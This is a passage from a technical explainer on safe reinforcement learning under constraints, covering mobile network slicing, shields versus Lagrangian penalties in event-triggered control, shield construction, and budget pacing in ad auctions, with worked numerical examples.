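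One method combines soft actor-critic with an augmented Lagrangian and a new way of training the multiplier network. It was tested on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. Compared with seven other methods, it had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its training curves fluctuated less than those of the earlier multiplier network. Keeping the augmented Lagrangian but training the network the old way made the oscillations larger. The overall comparison rescales each task's results between the lowest and highest scores, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how many unsafe steps remained.

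The limit in these tests was also looser than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues set $d=0.1$ instead of zero to avoid overly cautious policies. A state therefore passes if the robot has a 10% chance of an unsafe step immediately and no chance of one afterwards. This limit is much more local than one on an average over whole episodes, but it still constrains an average over what might happen next.

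The learned multipliers also show where the robot is at risk. In the goal task, they rose around obstacles as the robot went faster, because it needed more room to brake. Inside obstacles, they fell as speed increased. The network had correctly learned that a faster robot gets out sooner and so incurs less total cost under this cost function.

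## Slices of a mobile network: learning while customers are being served

The robots in the benchmark tests trained in simulation, where touching a hazard harms nobody. When a phone company lets an algorithm learn on its working network, the algorithm's decisions affect customers from the first day, so the limit has to hold during training as well as at the end.

### One network, several agreements

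*Network slicing* divides one physical mobile network into several virtual ones, called slices. Each slice has its own share of radio bandwidth, cable capacity and computing power, and serves one kind of use, such as video streaming or the remote control of machines. The customer who rents a slice signs a *service level agreement* that sets the performance the operator must deliver. The operator wants to honour every agreement with as few resources as possible, because resources that one slice does not need can serve another.

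Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *OnSlicing*, write this as a CMDP for each slice. An episode is one day of $T=96$ slots, each 15 minutes long. The state includes the time of day, recent traffic, the quality of the radio channel, the load on the servers and the cost so far that day. The action sets the slice's shares of each resource, along with some radio settings. With $u(a_t)$ for the total of those shares, the problem is

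$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C_{\max},$$

$$c(s_t,a_t)=1-\min\big(1,\;p_t/P\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the performance in slot $t$ and $P$ is the performance in the agreement. A video slice that needs 30 frames per second and gets 20 has a cost of 0.33. (For a delay target, where less is better, the ratio is inverted.) Performance above the requirement earns no credit, so 60 frames per second at dawn cannot make up for 20 in the evening. The threshold $C_{\max}$ is 5%, which allows $96\times0.05=4.8$ units of cost a day, where one unit is a whole slot without service.

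### Limits on a total and limits on each moment

A network also has a fixed capacity, and bandwidth allocations must stay within it at every moment, not just on average. In *CLARA*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021) therefore combine cumulative constraints with instantaneous ones. They simulated a base station that shares 100 megabits per second among video, voice calls and a low-latency data service. Every second, the policy chooses a bandwidth $b_i$ for each service before observing the demand $t_i$. The reward is total throughput, and each service has a cumulative cost, the unserved fraction of its demand.

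The services need separate costs because their traffic demands differ greatly. Voice callers made up about half of the users but less than 0.1% of the traffic demand, so a policy that maximised throughput alone could cut them off with almost no loss of throughput.

The instantaneous constraints cover total bandwidth and the average latency of each service. Bandwidth is the easy one. If the neural network outputs a number $x_i$ for each service, a final layer converts these numbers into shares of the total bandwidth $B$:

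$$b_i=B\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

The shares always add up to $B$, so this limit holds from the start of training. Latency has no such formula, so a second network learns to predict it. Another layer then moves the proposed allocation to the nearest one whose predicted latency is acceptable, though the actual latency may still be unacceptable if the prediction is wrong.

### Why the operator cannot simply train first

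Liu, Choi and Han (2021), in *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, tested whether simulation could replace live learning. Their system, SafeSlicing, treats average delay as the cumulative cost and capacity as the instantaneous limit. They trained a policy in a simulator built from measurements of their own test network, then ran it on that network. About 90% of delays were below 0.73 seconds in the simulator, but only 62% were on the network.

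The policy therefore has to keep learning after deployment, and with a fixed penalty, users often got poor service during that learning. With a delay limit of 0.6 seconds, a fixed-penalty learner met the limit only 57%, 23% and 43% of the time on the three slices. In the OnSlicing experiments, a fixed-penalty learner also violated the agreements more than 30% of the time while it was learning. A simple rule-based policy had no violations and used fewer resources than the learner for about the first 20 rounds of training.

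SafeSlicing replaced the fixed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. Its final policy had an average delay of 0.60 seconds, exactly the limit, and used 34% of the resources. The fixed-penalty learner used 47% and still averaged 0.71 seconds. But a multiplier rises only after customers have received bad service, so OnSlicing adds a second safeguard.

### Handing the rest of the day to a baseline

That safeguard is a *baseline policy*, a safe but wasteful set of rules that the operator already trusts. Liu and colleagues built it by running each slice on a small test network and searching a grid of settings for the smallest allocation that met the requirement at each traffic level.

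Before going live, the learned policy trains to imitate the baseline. A second neural network learns to predict how much cost the baseline would add between now and the end of the day. It gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$. In every slot the controller calculates

$$E_t=\sum_{m\le t}c_m+\mu_t+\eta\,\sigma_t ,$$

where the sum is the cost so far and η sets the degree of caution. It then chooses

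$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{the baseline's action} & \text{if } E_t\ge T\,C_{\max},\\ \text{the learned policy's action} & \text{if } E_t< T\,C_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

After a switch, the baseline runs for the rest of the day.

Suppose the cost so far is 3.2, the baseline would add 0.9 by midnight, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The learned policy then delivers half the required performance in each slot it controls, adding 0.5 to the cost each time. For simplicity, the forecast stays the same.

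| Cost so far | $E_t$ with η = 1 | $E_t$ with η = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4.5, continue | 4.1, continue |
| 3.7 | 5.0, switch | 4.6, continue |
| 4.2 | (baseline in control) | 5.1, switch |

With η = 1, the day should end at $3.7+0.9=4.6$, just inside the allowance of 4.8. With η = 0, it should end at 5.1 because the switch comes one slot too late. A single slot can add up to 1 unit, so with any margin below 1, the total can exceed the allowance even when the forecast is exact.

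The multiplier controls only the average cost over many days. The switch uses the actual cost of the day in progress, so it comes much closer to enforcing a per-episode constraint.

### What the test network showed

The OnSlicing test network had 4G and 5G base stations running on two desktop computers, and three smartphones in a metal cage that kept out interference. The three slices carried an augmented-reality app with an average round trip of 500 milliseconds, a video stream at 30 frames per second, and a remote-control service that had to deliver 99.999% of its messages. Traffic followed records from the Italian province of Trento, scaled down to suit the equipment.

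| Stage | Method | Resources used | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| During learning | OnSlicing | 29.07% | 0.06% |
| During learning | Switch only after the threshold has passed | 30.81% | 0.33% |
| During learning | No switch | 29.64% | 2.94% |
| After learning | OnSlicing | 20.19% | 0.00% |
| After learning | Baseline alone | 52.18% | 0.00% |
| After learning | OnRL, an earlier live-learning system | 23.08% | 15.40% |

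The switch cut violations from 2.94% to 0.06% without using more resources, which is strong evidence that it works on this network. The multiplier's contribution is less clear. The learner without a switch had far fewer violations than the one that exceeded 30%, but it also began by imitating the baseline, while the other started from scratch. Either the multiplier or the imitation could explain the improvement.

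The violation percentages are also hard to interpret. They probably measure how far the cost exceeded the threshold, unless the curve is an average over several runs. Liu and colleagues define a violation as a cumulative cost above the threshold, which suggests that the figures are the percentage of days over it. But a training round of 1,000 decisions contains only about ten days per slice, so one such day on one of the three slices would be about 3%, and the highest spike during learning was 1%.

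A separate mechanism enforced capacity, because three agents that decide separately can together request more than the network has. The controller of each resource raises a penalty when requests exceed capacity, and the agents revise their requests until they fit. This took 1.83 exchanges on average. Scaling every request down in proportion also respected capacity, but violations rose to 3.66% because the slices received less than they needed.

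Each simulated slot lasted five seconds. Training usually settled within 100 rounds, but at one decision every 15 minutes, those rounds would take a slice nearly three years. Liu and colleagues expect live learning to take weeks or months, and customers would depend on the switch for most of that time.

### If the baseline or the forecast is wrong

Switching to the baseline helps only if the baseline can still meet the agreement. Liu and colleagues recorded average violations of 0.66% on the 4G network, compared with none on 5G, because the available bandwidth could not carry peak traffic, and switching does not add bandwidth. A baseline tuned on today's apps may also fail when customers start using different ones, and the model that predicts its cost would have been trained under the same outdated conditions.

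Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) object in *SafeSlice* that the baseline relies on a grid search, which they consider infeasible in real time. An operator could run the search in advance and store the results, but these would cover only the conditions it had tested.

Liu and colleagues also added random noise with a variance of 1 to the forecast. Resource use rose to 52.91%, about the same as the baseline's, and violations rose to 1.03%. Such noise mostly causes early switches, because the controller checks the rule in every slot and a single forecast that is too high hands control to the baseline for the rest of the day. The test does not cover forecasts that are consistently too low, which would delay every switch. In one example from the test network, performance on the video slice suddenly collapsed, the baseline took over late, and the slice slightly missed its requirement. Liu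 and colleagues attribute such delays to states that were new to the predictor.

### Correcting single actions

SafeSlice corrects individual actions instead of handing over control for the whole day. The learned policy proposes an allocation every tenth of a second, and a model trained on past data predicts the average latency of each slice. If any prediction exceeds the limit, the controller substitutes the closest allocation whose predicted latencies are all within it. The published algorithm has no step for when no such allocation exists.

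In simulations with recorded virtual-reality traffic, this cut violations of the momentary limit by up to 93% compared with the alternatives. One alternative, soft actor-critic with a multiplier, did well when conditions matched its training but poorly when traffic or the latency limit changed.

The latency model had a typical error of 4.42 on a scale from 0 to 50, presumably in milliseconds, and the latency limits were 10 and 5 milliseconds. A designer could require predictions to stay one typical error below the limit, but with a limit of 5 this would allow only allocations with a predicted latency below about 0.6. Nagib and colleagues found that SafeSlice did worse after the limit changed, and suggested that prediction errors matter more when the limit is tight.

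*SlicePlanner* (Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili, 2026) checks each change both before and after making it. Its model gives a low and a high estimate of the effect of each possible change. A change passes only if the pessimistic estimates of throughput and latency satisfy every slice's agreement and the change fits rules extracted from past measurements. A language model helps choose among the candidates but cannot bypass these checks. If no candidate passes, the controller leaves the network as it is. After making a change, it waits, measures again, and restores the old setting if performance has not improved or has worsened in another slice.

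In simulation, the low-latency slice violated its delay limit 6.8% of the time with this system, 11.2% without the check afterwards, and 13.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollback is useful, but it shortens failures rather than preventing them. On the physical test network, which had only two devices, the controller waited 10 seconds before judging a change, a thousand times the 10-millisecond delay limit of the simulated low-latency slice.

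Spare capacity is another way to protect customers. In *A Hard and Soft Hybrid Slicing Framework for Service Level Agreement Guarantee*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022) simulated a common slice that any user could draw on. It started with 30 of the 100 blocks of bandwidth, which the learner gradually moved to the individual slices. They claim that the agreements held throughout training. Their results support this for the low-latency slice, but the broadband slice met its agreement only after about 50 rounds.

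### An outage that fits inside the agreement

Even with a perfect baseline and a perfect forecast, OnSlicing protects only what its cost function measures. The daily allowance of 4.8 units covers 72 minutes with no service, and every slot counts the same however many people are using the slice. If a video slice needs 60% of the bandwidth in the evening and 10% before dawn, cutting it off for an hour adds 4 units of cost at either time but saves six times as much bandwidth in the evening. An optimiser would therefore tend to use the allowance when the most people are watching. The switch would permit this as long as the baseline could finish the day with less than 0.8 units of further cost, allowing for the margin. The reported results don't suggest that the learned policy did this, but a violation rate of zero doesn't rule it out.

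A plain average is weaker still. Under SafeSlicing's limit of 0.6 seconds, a slice could have a delay of 0.4 seconds for 22 hours of the day and 2.8 seconds for the other two, since the average would be exactly 0.6 seconds.

The remote-control slice in OnSlicing has the largest gap between the agreement and the cost. The agreement requires 99.999% of messages to arrive. If only 95% arrive in every slot, the cost is $1-0.95/0.99999\approx0.04999$, just below the threshold of 0.05. The slice could therefore lose 5,000 times as many messages as the agreement allows, all day, without a recorded violation. Setting the cost to 1 for every slot that misses the target would close most of this gap but would still allow four bad slots a day.

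Some experimental evidence suggests that a cumulative limit does not always prevent momentary failures. Liu and colleagues trained CLARA without the layer that corrects for latency, and this version did not reliably meet the latency limit in each slot. This evidence is indirect, because the cumulative limit was on unserved demand and the momentary one was on latency. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) reports a related problem in a simulated jamming attack, where rewards based only on throughput can hide degradation that a measure of long-term reliability reveals.

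Shorter windows help, but the limits still apply to averages. SlicePlanner's test network reacts when packet loss over the last 10 seconds exceeds 1.5%. With steady traffic, a complete dropout lasting a tenth of a second loses 1% of the packets in that window, so the network doesn't react. SafeSlice's momentary limit applies to the mean over a slice's users, so three players with latencies of 4, 4 and 19 milliseconds meet a limit of 10 because their mean is 9. *RSLAQ* (2025) instead measures the share of a slice's users who experience a violation, which in this example is one in three.

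Neither the reward nor the cost in CLARA directly counts users who leave. In its simulation, users of an underserved slice leave with a probability equal to the unserved fraction of demand. If a slice needs 100 units of bandwidth and gets 50, about half of its users leave, demand falls to around 50, and the recorded dissatisfaction drops to zero. Throughput is 50 before and after, so the reward does not change. Even so, CLARA kept many more users in an overloaded test than a simple rule that allocated bandwidth in proportion to demand, which lost all of its users.

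## Deciding when to transmit: a shield compared with a penalty

The OnSlicing tests left it unclear how much the Lagrange multiplier itself contributed. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a multiplier directly with an override, using the same safety test for both. The agent has to save communication, because a controller that sends fewer commands leaves more network, sensor and processor time for other uses.

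### How long to wait before acting again

Most digital controllers measure and respond at a fixed rate, even when nothing has changed. In this task, the agent chooses a control input, such as a motor torque, and how long to hold it before measuring again. A long wait saves communication but gives errors time to grow. The agent picks from eight waits, which range from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds for a pendulum balanced upright. The range is 0.04 to 0.32 seconds for a pole balanced on a moving cart (CartPole) and for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, hovering in a vertical plane.

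An episode lasts 50 seconds unless the system tips or drifts too far. The reward is higher for staying near balance and for waiting longer on average. A full pendulum episode takes 1,000 decisions with the shortest wait and 125 with the longest.

The learned policy succeeds by measuring often when the system is close to falling and rarely when it is near balance. A standard controller that always waited for the learned policy's average interval lost control after an average of 1.1 to 2.4 seconds, depending on the system.

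### One safety test, two uses

Before each action, a *run-time assurance* layer, which monitors proposed actions and intervenes to keep the system safe, predicts the tilt at the end of the wait:

$$\hat q_{k+1}=q_k+\tau_k\,\dot q_k+\tfrac12\,\tau_k^2\,\ddot q_k .$$

Here $q_k$ is the present tilt, $\dot q_k$ is how fast it is changing, $\tau_k$ is the proposed wait, and $\ddot q_k$ is the acceleration that a simplified linear model predicts for the proposed input. The *safety predicate* tests whether the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, which is 8.6° for the pendulum, 12° for CartPole and 9.6° for the quadrotor. If acceleration is ignored, a pendulum that leans 3° and is falling outwards at 20° per second has a predicted tilt of 7° after a wait of 0.2 seconds, which passes, and 11° after 0.4 seconds, which fails.

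If an action fails, the override replaces the agent's chosen wait with the minimum and its chosen input with that of a backup controller, a standard formula that responds in proportion to the current errors. The agent also loses 100 points of reward.

The penalty version still carries out the risky action, but counts a cost of 1 and subtracts the multiplier from the reward. Its budget is 0.01, so on average up to 1% of decisions may fail the test. Both versions learn with a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the future reward of every action on a finite list and picks the action with the highest prediction.

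### Results on three systems

A *hard violation* is a step in which the actual tilt exceeds the threshold. The table gives averages over three training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The best checkpoint is the saved policy with the highest reward per step during training.

| System | Method | Wait, best checkpoint | Hard violations | Wait, end of training | Hard violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
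| Pendulum | Override | 0.385 s | 0 | 0.343 s | 0 |
| Pendulum | Penalty | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 0.193 s | 43.49% |
| CartPole | Override | 0.308 s | 0 | 0.150 s | 0 |
| CartPole | Penalty | 0.149 s | 0.00% | 0.121 s | 0.26% |
| Quadrotor | Override | 0.281 s | 0 | 0.151 s | 0 |
| Quadrotor | Penalty | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 0.132 s | 59.35% |

At the best checkpoint, the penalty method waited 21% to 52% less than the override and was less safe on two of the three systems. The test failed in 6.21% of decisions on the pendulum and 35.45% on the quadrotor, so training had not met even the average limit of 1%.

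Individual runs could be much worse than the averages. The final violation rates of the three pendulum runs had a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points, so one run must have exceeded the threshold in at least 95% of its steps. Slow multiplier updates may partly explain this. Haroon and colleagues used a step size of 0.01, so even a policy that failed the test in every decision would raise the multiplier by less than 0.01 per update. A larger step size might have worked better, but they report no other.

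Haroon and colleagues suggest that the override allowed longer waits because the agent could try them without having to guard against a fall. Another test supports this explanation. When they trained without the override or its penalty, the average wait at the best checkpoint fell to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum, 0.167 on CartPole and 0.222 on the quadrotor. Much of the override's advantage disappeared by the end of training. On CartPole and the quadrotor, it then intervened on about 12% of steps, and the average waits were close to those of the penalty method.

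### Falls that barely register

Haroon and colleagues report that many of the penalty method's CartPole episodes ended early. Its violation rate of 0.26% doesn't reveal these failures because it is a share of time steps. The violation threshold and the tilt that ends an episode are both 12°, so a fall adds at most one violating step. A cart that runs too far along its track ends the episode without adding any.

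Suppose 50 episodes last the full 50 seconds and another 50 end in a fall after 2 seconds. At an average wait of 0.121 seconds, the first group has about 20,700 steps and the second about 800. Half of the episodes end in a fall, but the violation rate over all steps is $50/21{,}500$, or about 0.23%.

The multiplier's signal has a similar weakness, because a failed episode stops producing costs. Haroon and colleagues call the failure invisible to this signal, but that seems too strong, because the safety test failed in 19% of decisions on average at the end of training, far above the 1% budget. The spread shows that nearly all of these failures came from one run. Counting failed episodes separately, or adding a cost for all the time lost after a fall, would have exposed the problem.

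### What the zeros rest on

Haroon and colleagues describe the override's zeros as true by construction, but they prove only that a weighted sum of squared errors does not grow in the linear model when the backup takes over within the motor's limits. They acknowledge that the tilt itself can still grow for a while, and that the result does not by itself cover the real, nonlinear system. The zeros therefore also depend on the one-step prediction being accurate enough.

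The penalty method compared better with the override on a fourth system, a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, for which Haroon and colleagues replaced DQN with soft actor-critic. At its best checkpoint, the penalty method had no hard violations and an average wait of 0.312 seconds, against 0.302 seconds with the override. The proof does not cover the override on this system, and each method had only one training run. Still, the result suggests that the penalty method did poorly earlier partly because it was combined with DQN.

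### Working out which states are safe

An override that looks only one action ahead can detect danger too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave a general method for planning further ahead. It needs a safety rule that a computer can check and a model of how the environment responds to actions. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include every possible response.

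The method treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. The shield then permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this set.

As an example, take a solar-powered sensor whose battery must never run empty. Its charge comes in whole units, and the rule is that at least 1 unit must remain. Each minute, an idle sensor can sleep, which uses no power, or start a transmission. A transmission takes two minutes, cannot be interrupted, and uses 2 units per minute. The panel adds 1 unit in a sunny minute and nothing in a dark one. The calculation works backwards from the rule:

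1. If the sensor is halfway through a transmission with 1 or 2 units left, a dark minute would empty the battery, so these states are unsafe.
2. Starting a transmission with 3 or 4 units could lead to one of those states, and starting with fewer could break the rule within a minute. The shield blocks all of these starts.
3. An idle sensor with at least 1 unit is safe because it can always sleep.

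The shield therefore permits a transmission only when the battery holds 5 or more units, since two dark minutes would take the charge from 5 to 3 and then to 1. A test that covered only the next minute would permit a transmission to start at 3 units, after which nothing could guarantee the battery's safety. At or above the 5-unit threshold, the agent can learn which messages are worth sending.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second and there may be no outflow, so their shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

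A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of replacement for physical systems. The first hands control to a backup, as Haroon and colleagues' override and OnSlicing's switch do. The second makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the system safe.

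### Permitting a small risk

The battery shield blocks a transmission at 4 units even if two dark minutes in a row are rare. A *probabilistic shield* allows some risk. The one in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the highest probability of obeying the rule over the next $k$ steps after each action, and uses a threshold to decide which actions to block.

Suppose each minute is sunny with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A transmission from 4 units breaks the rule only if both minutes are dark, so the risk is $0.2^2=4\%$. A transmission from 3 units breaks it unless both minutes are sunny, so the risk is $1-0.8^2=36\%$. A shield with a 5% risk limit over two minutes would permit the first transmission and block the second.

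But small risks add up. The shield permits each transmission from 4 units, yet ten of them would break the rule with probability $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a *violation budget*, the maximum probability of breaking the rule allowed over the rest of the run. After each action, every possible next state receives a budget, and the average of these budgets cannot exceed the present one. A state in which the rule is already broken has a budget of 1.

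If the sensor starts with a budget of 5% and transmits from 4 units, the budget $v$ that remains after a successful transmission must satisfy

$$0.04\times1+0.96\,v\le0.05,$$

so $v$ is at most about 1.04%. This is too little for another transmission with a 4% risk. The shield would, however, permit the agent to transmit with probability 0.26 and sleep otherwise, since $0.26\times4\%=1.04\%$. As with the expected-cost limit, using the whole allowance can require a coin toss.

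### Moving to the nearest permitted allocation

SafeSlice's method of replacing a forbidden allocation with the closest permitted one is called *projection*. Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar (2018), in *Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this to assign ambulances to base stations and bicycles to docking stations. Their limits fix the total number of vehicles and set a minimum and maximum for each region. For a proposed allocation $a$, the method solves

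$$\min_z\;\sum_k(z_k-a_k)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k z_k=C,\quad L_j\le\sum_{k\in G_j}z_k\le U_j\ \text{ for every region } G_j ,$$

where $C$ is the total available, and $L_j$ and $U_j$ are the limits for region $G_j$.

Suppose a city has 20 ambulances and the network proposes 10, 8 and 6 for three stations, a total of 24. The first two stations are in a region that may have at most 14. The nearest allocation that meets both limits is 8, 6 and 6.

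The drawback is that, during training, the method improves the policy by calculating how predicted future reward changes around the original proposal of 10, 8 and 6, which the system could never carry out. The part of the algorithm that makes this prediction learns only from allocations that the system did carry out. Bhatia and colleagues therefore also build the limits into the network's final layers, as CLARA did for total bandwidth, so that training uses the permitted output. One version of these layers handles only some regional limits, and another handles any regions nested inside one another.

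The numerically nearest allocation may not have the most similar effects. Taking two ambulances from a busy station counts the same as taking two from a quiet one, even if people near the busy station will wait much longer.

### When the model or the rule is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the sensor's radio used 3 units per minute instead of the 2 in the model, the shield could allow a transmission that starts with 5 units in the battery and empties it. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee that the shield is correct only while the environment behaves as the model allows.

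Learning the model from data also introduces errors. Suppose a designer records ten minutes and all are sunny, which happens about 11% of the time if each minute is sunny with probability 0.8. A shield built on the observed frequency would put the risk of transmitting from 4 units at zero and always allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a confidence interval and plan for its worst case. Here a 95% interval puts the chance of a dark minute as high as 31%, so the worst-case risk of two in a row is 9.5%, and a shield with a 5% budget would not always let the sensor transmit.

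They tested both approaches on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid puzzle and *Pac-Man*. Shields built on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level with small or moderate amounts of data. The worst-case shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data, and with very few samples the method sometimes could not construct a shield. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests cannot detect small differences in risk. The method also needs many samples of every action in every state, which are much easier to collect in a simulator than on a working system.

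An agent can instead collect the data as it goes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield during training, but the agent may have to try actions the shield does not allow to learn whether they are safe. Sensors can also be wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles this by choosing actions for a set of states the agent might be in, though it still requires a model of the parts of the environment that affect safety.

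An override can sometimes compensate for errors in its own model. Haroon and colleagues reduced the pendulum's mass by 30% without updating the controller. The override acted on 30% of steps and the average wait fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds, but all 100 episodes stayed stable. This is reassuring for errors of that size, although the result comes from a single trained policy.

More data cannot correct a rule that leaves out a harm. *ShieldNN* (2020) describes a filter that kept a simulated car away from obstacles. After 6,000 training episodes, an agent trained without the filter hit the curb 8% of the time, compared with 30% for one trained with it. The filter's rule covered obstacles but not curbs, so steering away from an obstacle could send the car into a curb.

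### When the shield blocks useful actions

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if a violation is possible under the model. The shield can still be too cautious if the model includes events that never happen. If the panel always delivered at least 1 unit in any two minutes, transmitting from 4 units would be safe, but the battery shield would block it. A shield's caution also depends on how much risk it permits. In the lava-avoidance task of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava.

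*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter, such as a shield, can still approach the best performance possible under the safety constraint if the filter is permissive enough. However, the proof only covers performance after unlimited training, and a filter built from scarce data or a crude model may be too restrictive.

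### When someone removes the shield

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. If the shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent gets the full reward for the result, the agent has no reason to stop proposing that action. A penalty for each replacement discourages this, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee a final policy that avoids unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

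To study this dependence, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents in various configurations and tested them with and without run-time assurance. They concluded that training with it always carries a risk of dependence. In an extreme case, Haroon and colleagues fixed the pendulum's wait at 0.40 seconds and let the agent learn only the torque. The override intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the average wait fell to 0.118 seconds.

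*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter remains in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in both training and deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This is the better approach when the filter is reliable, but the filter then must not fail, and in this case it relies on a learned estimate of safety.

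*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. That is risky if the shield worked by removing unsafe actions from the agent's options, because the agent never tried them and may have no useful estimate of their value. For example, a sensor that was always blocked from transmitting with 3 units left has no experience of what happens when it does.

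## Advertising budgets: how a bidder spends the slack in an average

A spending cap is one of the easiest rules to enforce with a shield, because software can check the remaining budget before each purchase. Online advertisers set such caps, but many also require a minimum average return across thousands of purchases. Each bargain then leaves slack in the average, which bidding software can use to pay more for another purchase than it is worth.

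### Turning a budget into a bid

When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the empty advertising slots almost instantly. An advertiser may enter many thousands of these auctions a day, too many to set each bid by hand, so it gives *automated bidding* software a goal and some limits, and the software works out the bids. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such software as near-universal on mature advertising platforms.

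The bid rule is simplest for a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. An advertiser's own bid then decides whether it wins, but not how much it pays. Write $v_j$ for the value of slot $j$ in dollars, $p_j$ for its price, and $x_j$ for the decision to buy (1) or not (0). With a budget of $B$, an advertiser that wants the most value after costs solves

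$$\max_x\;\sum_j x_j(v_j-p_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j x_jp_j\le B .$$

Pricing the budget with a Lagrange multiplier μ gives

$$\sum_j x_j\big(v_j-(1+\mu)p_j\big)+\mu B .$$

Each slot now has its own term, so the advertiser should buy a slot whenever $p_j<v_j/(1+\mu)$. It does not know $p_j$ in advance, but a bid of

$$b_j=\frac{v_j}{1+\mu}$$

wins exactly those slots. With μ = 0.5, every dollar spent counts as $1.50, and a slot worth $3 gets a bid of $2. Only slots priced exactly at the cut-off tie. Among thousands of small purchases they hardly matter, unlike on the power grid, where one tie decided the whole policy.

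### Keeping spending on pace

The right μ depends on prices that the advertiser has not seen yet. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur's *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019) introduced *adaptive pacing*, which adjusts the multiplier after every auction. If the budget has to last for $T$ auctions, the target is to spend $\rho=B/T$ in each. With $z_t$ for the amount actually spent in auction $t$ and $B_t$ for the money left, the rules are

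$$b_t=\min\Big(\frac{v_t}{1+\mu_t},\,B_t\Big),\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\min\big(\bar\mu,\;\max(0,\;\mu_t+\epsilon(z_t-\rho))\big),$$

where ε is the step size and $\bar\mu$ is a maximum.

With $100 for 1,000 auctions, the target is 10 cents per auction. If ε = 0.1, buying a slot for 60 cents raises μ by 0.05, and each auction without a purchase lowers it by 0.01. *Where the Bidding Never Stops* (Simmons, 2019) summarizes the method as bidding lower after a win and higher after a loss. That is nearly right, but a win at 4 cents also leads to higher bids, because it costs less than the target.

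The cap at $B_t$ is a hard stop, so the budget holds in every run, not only in expectation, but the money can run out early. Gaitonde and colleagues restate a bound on how early this can happen. With suitable settings, the bidder stops at most $\bar\mu/(\epsilon\rho)+\bar v/\rho$ auctions before the end, where $\bar v$ is the highest possible value. For a million auctions with a top value of $1, a target of 10 cents, $\bar\mu=9$ and ε = 0.001, the bound is the last 9% of the campaign. For 100 million auctions and ε = 0.0001, it is less than 1%.

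Adaptive pacing also comes close to the best selection an advertiser could have made with hindsight. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), the expected shortfall grows only as $\sqrt T$. This assumes that the auctions are second-price, that the bidder knows its values before it bids, and that pairs of value and price are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Balseiro and Gur's proof placed further restrictions on the distribution, but later work relaxed them.

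A new competitor or a sudden change in traffic breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. If prices and values can follow any pattern, the guarantee is a ratio equal to the highest value divided by ρ. This ratio is 10 in the example, so the bidder may get only a tenth of the value it could have won with hindsight, because it cannot tell whether to spend now or save for something better. Gaitonde and colleagues therefore compare pacing with a more modest standard, the sequence of multipliers that would spend exactly ρ per auction in expectation. They note that this sequence does not necessarily buy the most value.

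Many exchanges, including Google's in 2019, have also moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. A single multiplier is no longer optimal in general in these auctions, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes, although it remains common. Recent learned bidders still work by choosing multipliers. The policy in *PRO-Bid* (2026) outputs one pacing parameter at each step, and *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) handles bidding under several limits by continually tuning the multipliers in a fixed formula.

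### One budget for the whole of learning

Bidding with a budget is a special case of *bandits with knapsacks*, in which each action uses up some of a limited resource and the learner has to stop when the resource runs out. Unlike in a CMDP, an action affects later rounds only through how much of the resource is left.

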